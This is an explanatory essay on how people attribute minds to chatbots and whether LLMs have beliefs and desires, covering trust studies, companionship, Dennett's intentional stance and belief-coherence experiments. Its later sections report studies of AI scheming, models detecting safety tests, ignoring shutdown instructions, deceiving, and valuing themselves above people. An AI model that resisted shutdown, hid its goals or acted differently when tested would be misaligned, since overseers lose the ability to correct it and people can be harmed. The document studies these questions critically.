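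The video that explained LLMs as machines did not detectably reduce the mental capacities people attributed to them, although Weizenbaum had hoped that explanation would dispel the magic. Ratings for feelings were already too low to fall much, but ratings for cognitive capacities were not.

### Trust and reliance

On factual questions, people's trust in a chatbot depends mainly on how capable it seems. This evidence gives little support to critics of human-like chatbots, who worry that people who see a mind in a chatbot will rely on its answers too much. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, participants trusted the most competent chatbot 2.3 points more than the least competent one. Warmth added about 0.6 points and cognitive empathy about 0.5. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human to participants but did not increase their trust.

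Colombatto and colleagues measured both what people said about ChatGPT and whether they followed its advice. Participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw "ChatGPT's choice", and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. When it conflicted with their own answer, they switched in 58% of cases, and ended up no more accurate than before. People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, but people who thought it more conscious did not, and those who attributed more feelings to it took the advice slightly less often. People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT did say that they trusted it more in general, so a study that measured only stated trust would have supported the critics. These findings are correlations,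 so they cannot show that changing someone's view of ChatGPT would change what they do.

In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants watched a video or none, then answered eight obscure factual questions with the help of responses from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The video presenting LLMs as companions had led people to attribute more of a mind to LLMs, but it did not make them follow Theta more often. In the first experiment, people who watched it had trusted LLM output somewhat less than those who watched the video presenting LLMs as tools.

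People who watched the machine video agreed with Theta's self-contradictory responses 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants, but were no more suspicious of its consistent ones. Thinking of an LLM as a machine may help people notice when its answers don't make sense, even if it does not change their view of its mental capacities.

Working with Theta's flawed responses also seems to have changed some people's view of LLMs. Among viewers of the companion and tool videos, those who answered the questions before giving their ratings attributed less cognitive capacity to LLMs. This slightly supports the objection that mistakes can weaken the impression of a mind. But ratings of cognitive capacity did not clearly drop across all the groups combined, and ratings of emotional capacity did not change.

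All of this evidence concerns low-stakes questions, most of them factual. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the feelings people attribute to a chatbot may matter more when they want advice about relationships or mental health. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis of experiments with text-based conversational agents, in which human-like cues had, on average, a small positive effect on users' social responses, including trust and behaviour. The effect varied with the kind of cue and the task.

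### Companionship and attachment

Surveys of the general population are a poor guide to people who turn to chatbots for company. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, describes a survey of students who used Replika. Ninety per cent reported loneliness, and ninety per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Some described relief like that of therapy. The survey is evidence that many of these students valued the app, but it cannot show that the app made them less lonely, because they had chosen to use it.

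Ferrario and colleagues found that ethical studies of human-like chatbots focus on the risks, but that some defend these chatbots as good for well-being, autonomy and inclusion. A friendly chatbot may help people who find formal interfaces intimidating. These possible benefits don't depend on a false belief, because someone can find a program comforting without thinking it cares about them. But human-like cues can also make a chatbot seem uncanny, make angry users angrier or frustrate experienced ones.

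The same warmth may lead users to confide in a chatbot as they would in a friend, although a company receives the information. Kadambi and colleagues also cite the case of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after forming an intense relationship with a chatbot. One case cannot establish what part the relationship played, but it helps explain why researchers worry about emotional dependence. Ferrario and colleagues add that companies have an incentive to make chatbots human-like because it keeps people using them, while users and institutions may bear the harm.

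Researchers often describe these relationships as attachment or addiction. In a review that Dolan reports, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies did not demonstrate either. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when they are apart. Liking a chatbot or using it every day does not by itself amount to attachment. Relying on one for reassurance is an addiction only if the person loses control of the habit, neglects other priorities for it or carries on despite harm.

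The review assesses the available evidence, and some users may still be attached in the full sense. It was not exhaustive, and the researchers had to verify the included studies again because the original search records had not survived. Kadambi and colleagues cite survey evidence that many people in intimate relationships with AI systems felt distress when the system's behaviour changed. This resembles separation distress, which is only one of the four functions of attachment.

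Anthropomorphism may make problems more likely for some users. Dolan describes another study in which people with high attachment anxiety, which Bartz and her colleagues linked to anthropomorphizing gadgets, reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they tended to see the AI as human-like. Kadambi and colleagues also cite a longitudinal study in which people who anthropomorphized a chatbot more reported greater changes in how they related to other people. Neither correlation shows that anthropomorphism was the cause. Someone whose relationships are already changing may have more reason to treat a chatbot as a person. To test for causation, researchers would have to assign people to more and less human-like companions, as Kadambi's team did for short conversations, and follow them for months.

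## Whether machines can be said to believe and want, 1971–2026

Studies of users can show why people say a chatbot believes or wants something, but not whether they are right. That depends partly on what it takes to have a belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed one of the most influential accounts of belief, using a chess computer as his main example.

### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a human opponent could predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the opponent works it out from the state of the machine's parts and the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the opponent ignores the physics and follows the program's instructions, assuming the machine works as designed. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even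 their designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, from which the opponent asks which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess and the information the computer has.

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett set out the steps. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The predictor then expects it to act on its beliefs to get what it wants. Suppose the computer could take a knight but would lose a rook a few moves later. It has information about the whole board and its goal is to win, so the opponent can predict, without knowing anything about the program, that it will leave the knight alone.

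In 1971 Dennett avoided the question of whether the computer really had beliefs. He called it an intentional system, meaning only that people could explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Calling these "Intentional whatnots" instead would not change the predictions. By 1981 he had gone further, claiming that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and voluminously is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that there is nothing more to being one. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Dennett also considered himself a realist because, although people can choose whether to use the strategy, how well it predicts a system's behaviour is an objective fact.

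The obvious objection is that far too many things would be believers. A thermostat turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. An electrician explaining to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning said that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets "tricked" into a worse one. Even a lectern behaves as if it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there.

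Dennett excluded the lectern because everybody already knew it would not move, so attributing beliefs to it added no predictive power. He did not exclude the thermostat or the lightning, because the strategy works on them at least a little, and he thought it futile to look for a line between things that really have beliefs and things that people find it handy to treat as if they did. He argued that there are still enormous differences of degree. A thermostat has perhaps half a dozen belief-like states, and they are barely about temperature, since the same device with different attachments could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers let it see people shivering, taught it some geography and had it buy its own fuel, each addition would reduce the number of other jobs the same internal organization could do, and it would become more natural to say that its beliefs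 are about heat and this room.

The reply explains why a person's beliefs are so much richer than a thermostat's. It won't persuade anyone who is certain that a thermostat has no beliefs and rejects the definition for that reason. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected to other parts of the theory in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s (Stich, 2011). He criticized Dennett for treating beliefs as useful fictions and for assuming that believers are ideally rational. People often reason badly, so the beliefs they ought to have are an uncertain guide to the ones they do have. Dennett accepted that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

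Stich also discusses an example of Dennett's that bears on LLMs. Two robots, Ruth and Sally, act just like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally runs a different program that produces the same actions. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs. If Dennett is right, the fact that an LLM works by predicting text does not show that it has no beliefs. A critic would have to show that attributing beliefs to it is a poor way to predict its behaviour, or reject interpretationism.

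### How mentalistic language can mislead researchers

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published a paper on bad habits in AI research. According to Dr. Dobb's, one of the three main mistakes he criticized was the use of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott argues that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND begs the question and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He recommends calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone can be convinced that G0034 implements part of understanding.

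Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, urged researchers to be careful about saying that an LLM "knows" or "believes" something. Suppose someone asks which country is south of Rwanda and a program answers "Burundi". Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, argued that the underlying model has only estimated which words are likely to come next, which is different from knowing where Burundi is. A model can also estimate that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", though those words state no fact that it could know. He accepted the intentional stance as shorthand. When people say that their phone thinks they are in the car park, it does no harm because nobody takes it seriously, but he feared that people would take such talk seriously when it was about LLMs.

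Many readers took this to mean that LLMs are only text predictors and can never have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, replied that he had been asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. In his view, it applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and then act differently. A simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot and see whether it is full of water. The word becomes more apt as developers add vision, web access, the ability to run code and perhaps a robot body. Many assistants now have the first three, so by Shanahan's own criterion "believes" needs fewer caveats than it did in 2022. The criterion also closely resembles Dennett's point about the improved thermostat, which suggests that the two philosophies differ less over today's systems than in their slogans.

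Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common human-like descriptions have become. They used a program that blanks out a term such as "the model" in a sentence and estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". In January 2023, just over 40% of abstracts of computer science papers that mention LLMs had at least one sentence where the human pronouns fitted better. By December 2024, the share was 48%. This shows how researchers write, but one such sentence in an abstract is poor evidence that anyone has been misled.

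Ibrahim and Cheng's more important argument is about assumptions that would survive a change of vocabulary. They list five: that human-like methods are the best way to train models, that models must reason about human values to be safe, that tests made for people measure what models can do, that human-like behaviour reflects human-like intentions, and that talking to a model resembles talking to a person. Tests made for people can miss a model's weaknesses. For example, a model can do worse on a task merely because the task is rare in its training data, and an exam designed for people would not test for that. Ibrahim and Cheng concede that thinking of models as human-like has also been productive. It helped to inspire having models work through problems step by step in words, though later researchers have had models reason in their internal numerical states instead. They want researchers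 to use both anthropomorphic and non-anthropomorphic approaches.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, warned in 2008 against using analogies with people to predict what such systems will do. His example was old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists assumed that a creature with a separate evolutionary history would share human tastes. Yudkowsky also warned that a machine without human motives may lack human restraint.

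The sharpest recent dispute is over whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals that conflict with what people want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers collected many such stories without asking how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped that his own chimpanzee would become an interpreter, recorded every session and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs, after which funding for the field collapsed.

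Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and unclear theories. They also object to the language used in these studies. In one, models could tell better than chance whether a transcript came from a safety test, and the researchers concluded that models often "know" when they are being tested. Summerfield and colleagues respond that a program trained to tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones does not therefore know whether its own computer is indoors. They also criticize experiments that give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down. Sometimes ignoring the second instruction sounds like resistance, but a model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver in the same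 way without alarming anyone.

These are good reasons to distrust particular conclusions, and someone could run the dessert comparison as an experiment. But they are not evidence that models don't scheme, and Summerfield and colleagues say they take that risk seriously. They are less convincing when they compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home. Betrayal on stage has no real victims, but a model that plays a schemer while connected to real email accounts can do harm, whatever it believes.

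### The case for saying that models believe and want

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who contrasted ELIZA with LLMs, defend the boldest position, that models such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and argue that answering requires knowledge, which requires belief. A critic can object to the first step by saying that ChatGPT only produces text that people can use as answers. Whether it really answers questions is close to what the two sides disagree about.

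Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the question as interpretationists. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) quotes their definition, which is close to Dennett's. The definition makes the question partly empirical, but it doesn't specify how accurate the predictions of behavior have to be.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers need concepts like belief and desire even if they doubt that LLMs have minds. He points out that a researcher who finds the concepts "kill" and "humans" active inside a system still cannot tell whether it is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to a complete thought, because a system that believes that a war has started is very different from one that has the goal of starting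 a war. Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes, which include the models and goals of systems that may have no mind. In this sense, even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. The proposal lets researchers with different views of machine minds work on the same problem, but "the model has this goal" then means less than most people would mean by "the model wants this".

Anthropic argued in 2026 that people can predict what an assistant such as Claude will do by reasoning about its human-like persona. This partly answers Yudkowsky, because an LLM learns from text that people wrote, so comparing it to a human should work better than comparing an alien to one. Summerfield and colleagues themselves allow that models could copy the deceptions and power struggles described in their training data. Some critics of mentalistic language also accept a version of Anthropic's argument.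 Shanahan suggests that people can use human terms fairly safely if they treat an LLM's behaviour as role play, and Ibrahim and Cheng recommend the same metaphor.

Deception is the hardest case to describe without words such as "believes". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A stick insect fools predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. To find out which of these a model resembles, researchers have to change what the model has reason to believe and see whether its behaviour changes to match. They could not describe the distinction they are testing without talking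 about beliefs.

Smith and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, think the labels are still hard to apply. When a prompt puts a model in a story that encourages lying, they cannot tell whether it is trying to deceive anyone or following an instruction to play a liar. They conclude that researchers lack the clear examples needed to check a lie detector for AI. Summerfield and colleagues have much the same worry, but Smith and colleagues regard talk of beliefs as indispensable.

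### Testing whether models have coherent beliefs

Smolin and Wilder based an experiment on the interpretationist definition of belief. They reasoned that if a model has a belief about a question, one number for the strength of that belief should be enough to predict its responses to many different forms of the question.

They tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases per domain and 16 separate prompts per case. In the first domain, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

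Three of the prompts asked how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease. The answer formats were a number, a five-point scale, and a choice of ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One gave no decision rule, four told the model to act if the probability reached a threshold, four offered a bet, and four stated how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other. The bets and costs matched the thresholds. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking when the chance of winning is above one in three, so a consistent agent that cares only about the average payoff should treat it like a threshold of 33.3%.

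Smolin and Wilder call the strength of the belief z. It lies between 0 and 1, and they have to infer it from the model's responses. For each kind of yes-or-no decision, they assume that

logit Pr(act | z) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). They estimate α, which reflects how inclined the model is to act, and β, which reflects how sharply its decisions depend on z. They require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes action more likely. Without restrictions of this kind, one number could encode any behaviour whatever, and the test would be worthless. To predict decisions under kinds of instruction that they had left out when estimating α and β, they include the threshold, τ:

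logit Pr(act | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Suppose z is 0.6 for a patient and the prompt sets a threshold of 33.3%. The odds are 1.5 for the belief and 0.5 for the threshold, so the belief's odds are three times the threshold's. If α is 0 and β is 1, the odds that the model will recommend screening are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If β is 3, the odds are 27 to 1, or about 96%. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would recommend screening every time, because 0.6 is above the threshold. The equation gets closer to that result as β increases.

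Smolin and Wilder then inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions in cases they had set aside, and did the same in reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, and guessing would score 0.5. The predictions also explained 60–90% of the variation in the responses (R²). Weaker models scored much lower and tended to require a higher probability before acting when the decision was presented as a bet. This inconsistency had largely disappeared in the strongest model. For the best models, predictions remained accurate in a domain not used to estimate α and β.

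Critics have argued that LLMs have no coherent beliefs because their answers change with the wording of the question. These results are strong evidence against that claim for capable models, at least on problems like these. They don't show that the beliefs are true, since a model can be consistently wrong. As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, they also don't show that z is a belief in any sense that an opponent of interpretationism would accept. The thermostat objection applies here too, because a medical risk calculator that compared a probability with a threshold would do very well in the kidney domain, and few people would say that it believed anything. Dennett could reply that the calculator handles only kidneys, whereas the same LLM also handles werewolves and social science. That is some of the variety he asked for, but every question in the study had two possible answers and called for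 a single decision.

The best models' beliefs were also easy to measure. Their answer to a single request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power that the researchers got from all the other responses. This is encouraging for detecting lies by comparing what a model says with what it believes. But unlike a deceptive model, these models had no obvious reason to hide their estimates.

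### Who has the beliefs, and whether models want anything

It is less clear whether the belief belongs to the trained model, which takes part in many conversations at once, to a single conversation, or to the persona the model adopts. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Two conversations with the same model can therefore end up with different beliefs about the same patient. Yet responses that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict those that followed another, so some of the belief seems to belong to the model. The experiment did not compare personas, which leaves open one of the harder questions about deception. A persona might sincerely assert something that the same model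 would deny in another role.

The experiment provides little evidence about wants, because most of the prompts told the models what to aim for. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested preferences more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had LLMs choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices fitted a single scale of value. Larger models' choices fitted better, much as the more capable models in Smolin and Wilder's study had more coherent beliefs. Some of the choices also implied that a model valued itself above certain people, which its developers presumably did not intend.

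A model that has to choose between two outcomes will produce a ranking even if it is indifferent between them, although indifference alone would not make the ranking consistent. The difference between choosing and acting matters more. People often say they would give up a lot for a cause and then do nothing about it, so their friends learn to predict them by what they do. By the interpretationist's standard, a model's ranking counts as what it wants only if it also predicts what the model does when it has tools and a task, and nobody is asking which outcome it prefers.
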